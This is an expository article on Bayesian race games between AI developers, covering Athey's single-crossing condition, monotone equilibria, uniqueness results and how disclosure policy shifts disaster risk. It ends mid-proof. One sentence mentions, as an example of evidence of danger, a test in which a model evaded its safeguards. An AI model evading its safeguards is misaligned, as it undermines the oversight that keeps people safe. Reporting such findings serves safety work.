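# Monotone pure-strategy equilibria in AI race games where developers have private information about capability

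## What is a race game with private information about capability?

A race game is a mathematical model of competitors who each want to finish first and can go faster by accepting more danger. In the AI version, the competitors are developers, either companies or states. The prize is commercial or military leadership, and the danger is a disaster that hurts every competitor, including the winner. The game has private information about capability when each developer knows its own capability but has to guess its rivals'.

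AI companies have to guess how capable their rivals' models are. They use new models internally before releasing them, so what a rival sells may lag well behind what it has. This problem became more important in practice in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies backed him. The obvious obstacle is that if one company slows down, a rival may not, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this obstacle in a model of two firms. In the model, hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that stops cooperating can build a bigger lead before the other can respond.

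In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The previous result, by contrast, seems to favor openness. Explaining how both results can be right requires some vocabulary from game theory.

### Types and beliefs

Two AI developers, A and B, are each deciding how hard to race. Each has a capability, which is roughly whatever lets it go faster without cutting corners, such as talent, chips, or a better training method. Each knows its own capability but not the other's. A's best choice depends on what B will do, which depends on what B thinks A's capability is. A has to guess that too, and so on without end.

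Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, thought this regress was the main reason game theory had made so little progress with such situations. His example was two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs or finances. He avoided the regress by adding a lottery that fixes each player's private facts before anyone acts. Every player knows the odds of the lottery but sees only their own draw, which Harsanyi called the player's type. Players' guesses about each other's guesses then need no separate treatment, because they all follow from the same known odds.

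Economists call the result a Bayesian game. Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, a set of MIT lecture notes, defines it as a list of six things, and each has a counterpart in an AI race:

- the players, here the developers;
- the actions open to each, such as how much effort to put into speed and how much into safety;
- the payoff parameters, facts about the world that affect everyone's results, such as how dangerous the technology really is;
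- the types, what each developer privately knows;
- the payoffs, what each developer gets from every combination of actions;
- the beliefs, the probabilities that each type assigns to the payoff parameters and to its rivals' types.

The game has a common prior if all the developers' beliefs come from the same probability distribution. This is a strong assumption for AI companies, which publicly disagree about how fast the technology is moving and how dangerous it is, but most race models make it. Armstrong and colleagues, for instance, draw each team's capability independently from the same uniform distribution, and every team knows this.

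### Strategies and equilibrium

A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each type a developer could have. The rule must cover types the developer did not draw, because its rival does not know the developer's type and has to respond to the whole rule.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each developer's choice is best for every type, given its beliefs about the others. In symbols, write $s_i(t_i)$ for the action that developer $i$'s strategy assigns to type $t_i$, $s_{-i}(t_{-i})$ for the rivals' actions, $\theta$ for the payoff parameters and $u_i$ for the payoff. The strategies form an equilibrium if, for every developer, every type and every alternative action $a_i$,

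$$E\left[u_i(\theta, s_i(t_i), s_{-i}(t_{-i})) \mid t_i\right] \;\geq\; E\left[u_i(\theta, a_i, s_{-i}(t_{-i})) \mid t_i\right].$$

The expectation is conditional on $t_i$ because a developer averages over what it does not know, having already seen its own type.

Suppose, for example, that developers A and B each draw a capability $x$ independently, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each then either races or holds back. If the rival holds back, racing is worth $x - 0.7$ more than holding back, after accounting for the danger. If the rival races, racing is worth $x - 0.3$ more, because a developer that holds back would lose the market. A developer with capability above 0.7 therefore races whatever its rival does, and one below 0.3 never races. Between those values, a developer's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race.

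Suppose B races whenever its capability is at least 0.5. A puts the chance of B racing at one half, so racing is worth $x - 0.5$ to A on average, where $x$ is A's capability. A should therefore race exactly when its capability is at least 0.5. The same calculation holds for B. Each rule is the best reply to the other, so together they form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the only one in this example.

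The rule "race at 0.5 or above" is a pure strategy because each type takes one definite action. Under a mixed strategy, some types randomise, for example by racing with probability one quarter. The rule is also monotone, meaning that a higher type never chooses a lower action. A rule under which middling developers race and the weakest and strongest hold back would be pure but not monotone.

Analysts look for equilibria that are both pure and monotone because these predict that the most capable developers race hardest. They also let an outsider infer capability from conduct. In the example, a developer that races must be in the top half of the range, so an observer who sees it race should raise the estimate of its capability from 0.5 to 0.75. Randomising makes that inference less precise, and a non-monotone rule can invalidate it. Athey (2001), in *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence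 of Pure Strategy Equilibria*, made the same point about auctions and pricing, where monotone equilibria can have testable implications that mixed or non-monotone ones lack. Her paper gives a condition for such an equilibrium to exist, roughly that a player always has a monotone best reply when its rivals play monotone strategies.

The prediction that capable developers race harder depends on what counts as a higher action. Racing harder might mean spending more, releasing sooner or taking fewer precautions, and a developer can rank high on one of these and low on another.

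### When a rival speeds up

In the example, a developer has more reason to race if its rival is racing, so economists would call the developers' choices strategic complements. The choices are strategic substitutes if a developer eases off when rivals race harder. Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer set out the distinction for ordinary markets in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983). Their test is whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers the profit its competitors would gain from being slightly more aggressive themselves.

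Both patterns appear in models of AI development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three AI companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. When one company cuts its research to the level that would suit all three, the other two also slow down, but only part of the way, which is a weak form of complementarity. Gan warns that this response depends on how the prize is shared and may not always reinforce restraint.

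Developers' choices can be substitutes when one developer is far behind. If the leader speeds up, the laggard's chance of winning may shrink so much that catching up is no longer worth the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found something close to this in a model of rival states, where a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it draws level with the leader.

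The numerical example becomes a game of substitutes if the main danger comes from both developers racing at once, so that racing is worth $x - 0.3$ if the rival holds back and only $x - 0.7$ if the rival races too. The equilibrium stays the same. Each developer still expects its rival to race half the time, so it values racing at $x - 0.5$ on average and races when its capability is at least 0.5. The two games therefore can't be told apart by observing only which developers race.

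Complements give another reason to set mixed strategies aside. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones and both developers know that both have capability 0.6. Racing then gains 0.3 if the rival races and loses 0.1 if it does not. In one equilibrium, each races with probability one quarter, which leaves both indifferent. But if either developer comes to think its rival is even slightly more likely to race than that, racing becomes strictly better for it, and play moves towards both racing. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, cite a general result that when complements are strict, equilibria in which at least two players randomise are unstable under a broad class of learning processes.

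### Who knows what, and the sign of a policy

Armstrong and colleagues compared three information conditions, which later race models also use. With no information, developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each developer knows only its own capability, and with public information, each knows everyone's.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give historical examples of the other two cases. Their example of private information is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was hidden in closed cities that most maps left out. Their example of public information is the American and Soviet hydrogen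 bomb tests of 1952 and 1953, since each test showed the other country what its rival could do. Today's AI companies fall somewhere between the two, because anyone can test a released model but outsiders see little of the internal ones.

A transparency policy, in these terms, moves a race from private towards public information. Its sign is the direction in which it moves disaster risk, the expected probability of disaster averaged over all possible capabilities:

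$$\text{sign of the policy} = \text{sign of } (D_{\text{public}} - D_{\text{private}}).$$

The sign is positive if making capabilities public raises the risk and negative if it lowers it. The averaging matters because the same policy can help in one race and hurt in another. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that developers may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. A single race therefore cannot settle the sign. Developers who learn more will also choose differently, so an analyst has to compare two equilibria rather than change the information while holding behaviour fixed.

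In the numerical examples, suppose disaster is possible only when both developers race, and is equally likely each time they do. With private information, both race a quarter of the time in either version of the game. Now make capabilities public. In the version with complements, a developer with capability between 0.3 and 0.7 races whenever its rival is above 0.7, and both race at least 33 percent of the time. In the version with substitutes, that developer does not race when its rival is above 0.7. If two developers in that range meet, only one races, assuming neither randomises, so both race only 9 percent of the time. Disclosure therefore raises the risk of disaster with complements and lowers it with substitutes, although behaviour under private information was monotone and identical in both versions.

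### What there is to disclose

Public debate tends to treat transparency as a single thing. For a race game, at least three kinds of disclosure need separating.

Capability is how far along a developer is, so publishing it tells rivals whether they are ahead or behind. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, favour more disclosure about the models that companies use in-house, but they warn that if a company reveals that it has moved a large share of its computing power to internal use, competitors may feel compelled to speed up their own research. They suggest giving the sensitive details to regulators or to trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. Rivals learn nothing from a confidential report, so in the game the developers still have private information.

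Evidence of danger is what a developer has learned about the technology's hazards, for example from a test in which a model evaded its safeguards. If the hazard is common to all designs, the finding concerns every developer's prospects, so a rival that learns of it has reason to reconsider its plans. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on what they publish, found that they disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities, scoring 32 percent on risks.

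Safety practice covers the precautions a developer takes, such as monitoring, testing and limits on who may use a model. Unlike the other two, it is an action the developer chooses, and rivals who can observe it may respond to it directly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, mostly concerns safety practice. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits and sets no limit on how fast they develop.

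A single announcement can mix these kinds of information. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, including a large jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Competitors could learn about Anthropic's lead from these results, and everyone could learn what such models can do. The disclosures above change only what rivals know, whereas a company that shares its technology by publishing its methods changes what rivals can do.

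The first question is when equilibrium play is monotone, meaning that more capable developers race harder. The second is whether monotonicity is ever enough to determine if a transparency policy would help or harm and, when it is not, what else a regulator would need to know.

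## What does Athey's single-crossing condition require, and why does it yield an equilibrium?

The equilibrium in the two-developer example came from guessing a rule and checking it. Most race models are too complicated for that, but an analyst may still need to know whether a model has an equilibrium in which more capable developers race harder. Athey reduced this question to whether each developer wants to race harder when it is more capable, given that its rivals all do.

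Before Athey's work, Radner and Rosenthal (1982) proved in *Private Information and Pure-Strategy Equilibria* that a game with finitely many players and actions has a pure equilibrium if no single type has positive probability and each player's private information is independent of the other players' information and payoffs. Their theorem does not cover correlated types, and the equilibrium need not be monotone.

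### The property and the condition

Take one developer, a lower action $a_L$ and a higher action $a_H$, and a lower type $t_L$ and a higher type $t_H$. Write $U(a,t)$ for the expected payoff of type $t$ from action $a$. The payoff has the single-crossing property if, for every such pair of actions and types,

$$U(a_H,t_L)-U(a_L,t_L)\ \geq\ 0 \quad\text{implies}\quad U(a_H,t_H)-U(a_L,t_H)\ \geq\ 0,$$

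and if the same holds with both inequalities strict. So if a low type gains by moving from the lower to the higher action, every higher type gains too. Plotted against type, the gain from the higher action crosses zero at most once, and from below.

The single-crossing property restricts only the sign of a developer's gain from racing. Suppose a weak developer gains 5 by racing, a middling one gains 2 and a strong one gains 3. The property holds because all three gain. It would fail if the middling developer lost 1 instead, because the weak developer would still gain.

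Athey's single-crossing condition requires each developer's expected payoff to have the single-crossing property in its own action and type whenever all its rivals use monotone strategies. The condition does not have to hold when any rival uses a non-monotone strategy.

A developer's type can affect its expected payoff in two ways. A more capable developer may gain more from racing. If types are correlated, its capability is also evidence of its rivals' capability, and so of what they will do. The condition applies to the two effects combined, so if the evidence about rivals is strong enough, its effect can outweigh the direct advantage.

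Athey's first theorem states that if the condition holds and each developer has finitely many actions, the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium in which every developer's strategy is monotone. She assumes that each type is a single number from an interval and that the types have a bounded joint density, so no single type has positive probability. The developers may have different payoffs, and their types may be correlated.

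### A race with two actions

Suppose again that two developers draw capabilities independently, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a developer with capability $t$, racing rather than holding back gains

$$t-k+b\,p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the rival races. The number $k$ is the capability at which racing breaks even against a rival that holds back, and $b$ is the amount that a racing rival adds to the gain. The actions are complements if $b$ is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

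The draws are independent, so a developer learns nothing about its rival from its own capability, and $p$ is the same for all its types. The gain therefore rises one for one with $t$ whatever the rival's strategy, and the single-crossing condition holds for every value of $b$.

The equilibrium is easy to find. If the rival races at or above some capability $x$, then $p=1-x$, and the developer breaks even at $k-b(1-x)$. Call the capability at which a strategy switches from one action to the next its jump point. In an equilibrium where both developers use the same jump point,

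$$x=k-b(1-x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{k-b}{1-b}.$$

With $k=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, each developer races when its capability is above the jump point of 0.5, which happens half the time. Lowering $b$ to $-0.2$ raises the jump point to 0.667, so each developer races a third of the time.

Monotone play therefore does not require complements when types are independent. Complementarity describes how a developer responds to its rival, while single crossing describes how its choice varies with its own type. Correlated types can link the two, because a developer's own capability then affects what it expects its rival to do. With $b=-0.2$, suppose that an extra 0.1 of capability raised a developer's estimate of $p$ by 0.5. The gain from racing would then stop rising with capability, because the higher chance of facing a racing rival would cancel the benefit of the extra capability.

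### Jump points and the fixed point

With only two actions and a simple payoff, one equation gives the equilibrium. Athey's proof uses jump points to cover any finite number of actions and payoffs too complex to find the equilibrium by hand.

A monotone strategy over finitely many actions is a step function, so a list of its jump points describes it. If a developer chooses among slow, medium and fast, its strategy is given by two numbers, which are the capability levels at which it moves up to medium and to fast. Describing two such developers' strategies takes four numbers. The search for an equilibrium can therefore be limited to short lists of numbers instead of covering all possible functions from types to actions.

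Each list of rivals' jump points determines which jump points are a developer's best replies. An equilibrium is a combined list in which every developer's jump points are a best reply to the others'. Such a list is a fixed point, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees that one exists under four conditions.

1. The set of possible lists is closed, bounded and convex, which means that the average of any two lists is also a possible list. This is true of jump points in ascending order.
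2. Every list has at least one best reply. With finitely many actions each type has a best action, and single crossing ensures that a developer can choose these best actions so that they never fall as its type rises.
3. Limits of best replies are themselves best replies. This follows because no single type has positive probability, so a small shift in a rival's jump points changes its behaviour only slightly on average.
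4. The set of best replies to any list is convex.

The last condition is the hardest to verify. A developer can have several best replies when some of its types are indifferent between actions. Suppose one best reply switches from slow to medium at type 0.2 and to fast at 0.4, and another switches to medium at 0.6 and to fast at 0.8. Their average switches to medium at 0.4 and to fast at 0.6, so type 0.5 would choose medium, even though it chooses fast under the first best reply and slow under the second.

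Single crossing implies that medium is nevertheless optimal for type 0.5. Type 0.3 chooses medium in the first strategy, so it does at least as well with medium as with slow. By single crossing, so does type 0.5. But type 0.5 chooses slow in the second strategy, so slow is optimal for it, and medium must be equally good. Similar reasoning covers the other types and other averages. Without single crossing, medium could be a bad choice for type 0.5, in which case the set of best replies would have a gap.

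Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a fixed point, whose jump points determine each developer's strategy. A developer exactly at a jump point could choose either action, but this happens with probability zero, so it does not affect the developer's rivals.

The assumption that no type has positive probability matters for modellers who sort developers into a few tiers, such as leader, follower and laggard. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* that when bidders' values are discrete, a pure equilibrium can fail to exist even with two bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the values are correlated, deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. They show that a monotone equilibrium exists when discrete values are affiliated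 (a form of positive correlation), but only if bidders may randomise.

### A game where the condition fails

Radner and Rosenthal also gave examples of games without pure equilibria, and Athey uses one of them, a version of matching pennies, to show what her condition excludes. Two players each choose low or high. If their choices match, player 2 pays player 1 a dollar, and otherwise no money changes hands. All pairs of types between 0 and 1 are equally likely, except that player 1's type never exceeds player 2's. Types do not affect the payoffs, so a player's type matters only because it gives information about the other's.

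One can read this as a race between a laggard that wants to work on the same thing as the leader and a leader that wants to work on something else. Suppose the leader, player 2, chooses high when its type is above some jump point. A higher type for the laggard implies a higher type for the leader, which makes the leader more likely to choose high. The laggard wants to match the leader's choice, so its best reply is monotone in its own type.

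Suppose the laggard chooses high when its type is above 0.3. A leader of type $t$ knows only that the laggard's type is between 0 and $t$. If $t$ is above 0.3, the leader puts the probability that the laggard chooses high at $1-0.3/t$, which exceeds one half when $t$ is above 0.6. The leader wants to avoid matching the laggard's choice, so it chooses high below 0.6 and low above it. The single-crossing condition fails because the leader's gain from choosing high changes from positive to negative as its type rises.

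The game has no pure-strategy equilibrium, monotone or not. Either player can fix the average payment at 50 cents by tossing a coin, so player 1 must win exactly 50 cents on average in equilibrium. Each type of player 1 can also guarantee an average of 50 cents by tossing a coin, so almost no type can win more. Player 2 must therefore be equally likely to choose high or low, whatever player 1's type. This means that player 2 chooses high for exactly half of its types above 0.1, half of those above 0.11, and so on, and hence for half of its types in every interval, however short. No pure strategy can do this, because a pure strategy assigns each type a single action.

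This failure requires the two players' types to be correlated. If the types were independent, both players could choose high when their own type is above 0.5. Each player, whatever its type, would then face a rival equally likely to choose either action, and neither could do better by changing its strategy. The single-crossing condition would also hold, because a player's gain from choosing high would not depend on its type.

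### Continuous effort and winner-takes-all races

Developers usually choose from a continuous range, such as any level of spending or any safety level between 0 and 1. Athey approximates this range by dividing it into 10 equal steps, then 100, then 1,000, and takes a monotone equilibrium of each game. By Helly's selection theorem, any sequence of functions that never decrease and stay within the same bounds has a subsequence that converges at every point to another function that never decreases. Some subsequence of the monotone equilibrium strategies therefore converges to a monotone strategy as the steps shrink. Without monotonicity, the strategies could flip between low and high ever more rapidly and not converge to any strategy.

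If payoffs are continuous in actions, the limit is an equilibrium of the continuous-action game. At each stage no developer could gain by changing its action, and continuity ensures that the same is true in the limit. The argument also needs monotonicity, because pure equilibria can fail to exist in games with continuous actions. Athey reports that the known examples of such failures violate her condition.

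Many races violate the continuity assumption. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the team with the highest race score wins, so a team that is just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by cutting safety slightly. Athey notes that some games with such jumps have a pure equilibrium for every finite set of actions but none when the actions are continuous.

The limiting argument could fail if two developers chose the same level of effort with positive probability, and so tied. Athey's sixth theorem rules this out. Suppose that as the steps shrink, many types of both developers crowd around one level of effort. Once the steps are small enough, a developer in the crowd could go slightly above that level and beat nearly all the rival types there. This would take very little extra effort but sharply raise its chance of winning, so the crowding could not have been part of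 an equilibrium. Without crowding, payoffs are continuous where the limiting argument needs them to be, and the argument holds.

This argument works only if the developers in the crowd want to win. Athey therefore assumes that a developer's gain from winning, averaged over the cases in which it wins, rises with its type and does not fall as its effort rises. She also assumes that a developer can stay out without loss. Under these assumptions, the theorem covers all-pay auctions, which economists have used to model arms races. In these auctions, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins.

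In many races the leader is likelier to win but not certain to. Prokopovych and Yannelis (2023), in *On monotone pure-strategy Bayesian-Nash equilibria of a generalized contest*, prove that monotone equilibria exist in a model that covers both these races and those the leader always wins. They also let a contestant's costs and the value of its prize depend on what its rivals know and do, which suits a technology whose dangers everyone shares.

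### Several capabilities at once

A developer may have better researchers than its rival but fewer chips, and it may choose a research budget and a release date together. *Isotone Equilibrium in Games of Incomplete Information* (McAdams, 2003) extends Athey's theorem to such games, where types and actions have several components. One type counts as higher than another only if it is at least as high in every component, so these two developers are not ranked. The extended theorem therefore predicts less than Athey's, because a monotone strategy does not restrict which of the two races harder.

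McAdams keeps single crossing and adds a condition on each developer's own actions, called quasi-supermodularity. Roughly, if a developer benefits from raising one component of its action, it must still benefit from doing so when the other components are higher. For instance, if a developer would benefit from releasing sooner, that should still be true after it buys more chips.

Both proofs depend on showing that sets of best replies are convex. Reny (2011), in *On the Existence of Monotone Pure-Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games*, showed that this step is unnecessary. He used a stronger fixed-point theorem, by Eilenberg and Montgomery, which requires the sets only to be contractible. A set is contractible if it can be shrunk continuously to a point without leaving the set. A plus sign is contractible because its arms can retract to the centre, but it is not convex because the straight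 line between the tips of two neighbouring arms passes outside it.

Reny gives a short proof that a developer's monotone best replies form a contractible set. Let $\bar{s}$ be the developer's highest monotone best reply and $s$ any other. The proof slides a dividing line steadily from the top of the range of types to the bottom, with types below the line following $s$ and types above it following $\bar{s}$. Each type always uses an action that is optimal for it, so the combined strategy is still a best reply. It is also monotone, because $\bar{s}$ is never below $s$. When the line reaches the bottom, every type follows $\bar{s}$. This works for every $s$, so the whole set shrinks to $\bar{s}$.

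The difference matters when actions do not fall into a single order. Suppose a developer can specialise in one of three products or pursue all three. No specialism ranks above another, so a monotone strategy chooses one specialism for types below some threshold and all three products for types above it. The set of monotone strategies is shaped like a Y, with one arm for each specialism and a centre where every type pursues all three. Reny gives an action set with this structure and points out that Kakutani's theorem cannot apply directly, because no continuous reshaping turns a Y into a convex set. Reny's own theorem covers this case because a Y is contractible.

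Reny's proof requires only that when rivals play monotone strategies, a developer has at least one monotone best reply, and that combining two such replies, by taking the higher action for each type, gives another. Single crossing is a convenient way to guarantee the first requirement, but there are others. Reny and Zamir (2004) studied auctions in which the winner pays its own bid and found that monotone best replies can exist even where single crossing fails. A race model that violates single crossing may therefore still have a monotone equilibrium.

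### Monotone equilibria in bad actions

A monotone equilibrium can still make little sense. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (He, Sun and Xu, 2026) gives the example of an auction in which one bidder values the item at 5 or less and the other at 7 or more. In one equilibrium, the first always bids 5 and the second always bids 6. Both strategies are monotone because neither bid changes with the bidder's value. But the first bidder's bid of 5 is weakly dominated, meaning that some other bid, in this case 0, would never leave it worse off and would leave it better off if the second bidder unexpectedly bid low. In a race, the counterpart would be a developer with no chance of winning that commits to a dangerous technology only because it is sure it will never get to use it.

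That auction also has more sensible equilibria. He and colleagues showed that a monotone equilibrium without weakly dominated actions does not always exist. In their counterexample, two players each choose a pair of actions. The first player's only undominated choices are to raise one component or the other. Neither choice ranks above the other, so a monotone strategy that uses only these choices must make the same one for every type. Best replies then cycle, because whichever component the first player raises, the second player's response makes it better to raise the other. The game does have a monotone equilibrium, as the theorems of Athey, McAdams and Reny guarantee, but every such equilibrium uses weakly dominated actions.

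With a single choice, such as whether to race, the trouble is subtler. He and colleagues construct a game in which two players with independent types, spread evenly from 0 to 1, each choose a low or a high action. If player 2 switches to the high action at $x$, player 1's gain from the high action is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{4}-2x\right)\left(1+\tfrac{x}{6}-\tfrac{2}{3}t\right).$$

The second factor is always positive, so the sign of the gain depends only on $x$. All types of player 1 therefore agree on which action is better, so single crossing holds. The only monotone equilibrium has $x=7/8$, where every type of player 1 is indifferent.

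Player 1 is indifferent because two opposing effects cancel exactly in equilibrium. Its gain from the high action rises with its type when player 2 takes the low action, and falls with its type when player 2 takes the high action. If player 2 has even a tiny chance of choosing the wrong action by mistake, the effects no longer cancel, and low types strictly prefer the high action while high types prefer the low one. The equilibrium still exists, but the ordering it predicts is not robust to small mistakes.

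He and colleagues show that a stronger condition, increasing differences, prevents this. It requires that the gain from the higher action never fall as type rises, which orders the size of the gain by type as well as its sign. When actions have several components, the payoff must also be supermodular in them, meaning that raising one component increases the gain from raising another. Their first counterexample satisfies increasing differences but not supermodularity, so both are needed. Together they guarantee a monotone equilibrium that avoids weakly dominated actions and is robust to small mistakes. The race with gain $t-k+bp$ satisfies both conditions, because it involves a single choice and the gain rises with $t$.

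### When there is only one equilibrium

Athey's theorem guarantees at least one monotone equilibrium, but there may be several. This makes the effect of a policy harder to predict, because two equilibria of the same race can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

In the race with two actions, the equilibrium is unique if $|b|<1$, because when the rival's jump point moves, a developer's best reply moves only $|b|$ times as far. With $b=0.2$ and $k=0.6$, suppose a developer expects its rival to race only above 0.9. Its best reply is to race above 0.58. The rival's best reply to that is to race above 0.516, the next jump point is 0.503, and the sequence converges to 0.5. It does so from any starting point, because each reply shrinks the distance to 0.5 by a factor of five.

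Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, generalized this. They compare the slowest rate at which a player's gain from a higher action rises with its own type with the fastest rate at which that gain responds to changes in rivals' strategies. If the first rate is larger, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is monotone. In the race these rates are 1 and $|b|$, so the equilibrium is unique whenever $b$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The result also excludes mixed and non-monotone equilibria, because the gain rises with type whatever rivals do.

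The second number depends on how spread out capabilities are. Suppose $k=0.6$ and $b=0.2$ as before, but both developers' capabilities are known to be uniformly distributed between 0.45 and 0.55. A small shift in a rival's jump point now changes the rival's probability of racing ten times as much as before, and the race has three equilibria. If each developer expects the other to hold back, it would lose at least 0.05 by racing, so neither races. If each expects the other to race, it gains at least 0.05 by racing, so both do. In the third equilibrium, each races when its capability is above 0.5. All three are monotone, and the payoffs are the same as in the earlier race, which had only one equilibrium. When developers know that they are closely matched, their expectations about each other can matter more than their capabilities.

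Mason and Valentinyi's condition is easiest to meet when developers differ widely and know little about one another. Correlation between their types makes it harder to meet, because a developer's type then changes its beliefs about what its rivals will do. The condition does not require complements, and it allows negative as well as positive correlation. It is sufficient but not necessary, so a race that violates it may still have a single equilibrium.

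For continuous choices, Su and Xu (2026) use the same shrinking argument, known as Banach's fixed-point theorem, in *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium*. They assume that the return to extra effort diminishes quickly enough that each type has a single best choice, which moves only a little when rivals change theirs. Under further conditions, the unique equilibrium is monotone. *Unique equilibrium in contests with incomplete information* gives conditions under which contests have a unique pure equilibrium, including some cases with correlated types.

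Uniqueness also makes an equilibrium easier to compute. Athey suggested finding equilibria by solving for jump points on finer and finer grids. In her numerical trials, repeating best replies did not appear to converge, but it always does where the shrinking argument applies. Su and Xu also bound how far the equilibrium can move if the assumed distribution of types is slightly wrong. An AI race model needs such a bound because no one knows the true distribution of developers' capabilities.

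## Which payoffs and signals satisfy the condition, and which do not?

The single-crossing condition is laborious to check directly because it concerns a developer's expected payoff against every monotone strategy its rivals might use. Athey therefore looked for simpler properties of payoffs and types that guarantee it. In an AI race, whether the condition holds depends largely on whether developers' capabilities are correlated and whether a losing developer still bears the cost of racing.

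### Supermodular payoffs and affiliated types

A payoff is supermodular in two variables if raising one increases the gain from raising the other. For a developer's action $a$ and its type $t$, each of which can be low or high, this means

$$u(a_H,t_H)-u(a_L,t_H)\ \geq\ u(a_H,t_L)-u(a_L,t_L).$$

If the payoff is smooth, the equivalent test is $\partial^2 u/\partial a\,\partial t\geq 0$. With more than two variables, every pair has to pass.

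Log-supermodularity is the same property for the logarithm of a nonnegative function $h$, so it replaces differences with products:

$$h(a_H,t_H)\,h(a_L,t_L)\ \geq\ h(a_H,t_L)\,h(a_L,t_H).$$

Log-supermodularity concerns proportional gains. Suppose racing raises a developer's payoff from 10 to 12 if its rival holds back, and from 4 to 5 if its rival races. The absolute gain falls from 2 to 1 when the rival races, so the payoff is not supermodular in the two developers' actions. But the proportional gain rises from 20 to 25 percent, so the payoff is log-supermodular.

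Types are affiliated if their joint density is log-supermodular. The table below gives the probabilities for two developers, each with either low or high capability.

| | B low | B high |
|---|---|---|
| **A low** | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| **A high** | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The matching pairs multiply to $0.35\times0.35=0.1225$ and the mismatched pairs to $0.15\times0.15=0.0225$. The first product is larger, so the types are affiliated. A high-tier developer puts the chance of a high-tier rival at 0.7, and a low-tier developer puts it at 0.3. (Tiers keep the arithmetic short. Athey's theorems assume that types vary continuously.)

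With more than two tiers, affiliation is stricter than positive correlation. Suppose two developers are both low with probability 0.3 and both high with probability 0.3, and each of the four cases in which exactly one is middling has probability 0.1. Their capabilities are strongly correlated, but affiliation fails for the low and middle tiers because the developers are never both middling. The probability that both are low times the probability that both are middling is $0.3\times0$, which is less than $0.1\times0.1$, the product of the probabilities of the two cases with one low and one middling developer.

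### Why capabilities may be correlated

AI developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, read the same published papers and hire one another's staff. When chips improve or a useful method spreads, many developers become more capable at once. Athey mentions a similar case, in which firms' costs can depend on common input prices or on research that spills over between firms.

A simple model of this produces the table above. Suppose the field is equally likely to be in a good or a bad period, and each developer reaches the high tier with probability 0.82 in a good period and 0.18 in a bad one. Given the period, the developers' capabilities are independent. But developers don't observe the period directly, so a developer's own success is evidence that its rivals have also done well.

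Some resources instead make developers' capabilities negatively correlated. If the supply of chips or expert researchers is fixed in the short run, more for one developer means less for the others, so a developer with plenty should expect weaker rivals. A developer that makes a secret breakthrough may learn nothing from it about its rivals. The direction of the correlation is therefore an empirical question, and it can differ across sources of capability.

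### Two sufficient conditions

By Athey's third theorem, the single-crossing condition holds if the developers' types are affiliated and each developer's payoff is supermodular both in all the developers' actions and in its own action paired with any developer's type.

Suppose developer A is comparing a high action with a low one, while B uses a monotone strategy. A more capable B takes a higher action, which increases A's gain from the high action because the actions are complements. By assumption, neither developer's capability directly reduces that gain. The gain therefore never falls as either developer becomes more capable. When A becomes more capable, its gain is at least as large against each type of B, and affiliation makes the more capable types of B more likely. A's expected gain therefore never falls as A becomes more capable, so the single-crossing condition holds.

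This argument uses affiliation only to show that a more capable A should expect a more capable B. Athey notes that this weaker property is enough when payoffs are supermodular. The three-tier example has this property, even though its types are not affiliated. The chance that the rival is at least middling is 0.25 for a low developer, 0.5 for a middling one and 1 for a high one. The chance that the rival is high also rises with the developer's own tier.

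The third theorem has strict conditions. The developers' actions must be complements, and a more capable rival must never make a developer less keen to race, even if the rival's effort stays the same. A laggard that gives up when it learns how far ahead the leader is violates the second condition. He and colleagues describe a further result by Van Zandt and Vives that races meeting these conditions have a greatest and a least equilibrium, and that both are monotone.

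Two-player games of substitutes can sometimes satisfy the condition too. Athey points out that reversing the order of one player's actions turns substitutes into complements. For more capable developers to race harder on both sides, that player's types must also be reversed, and the reversed types are affiliated with the other player's types only if the original types are independent or negatively related. When they are negatively related, a strong developer expects its rival to be weak and hold back, which gives it another reason to race when actions are substitutes.

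Under Athey's fourth theorem, which concerns proportional gains, the single-crossing condition holds if the types are affiliated and each payoff is nonnegative and log-supermodular in all actions and types together. The proof for two developers has three steps.

1. Replace B's action with B's monotone strategy. A higher type of B still means a higher action, so A's payoff remains log-supermodular in A's action and the two types.
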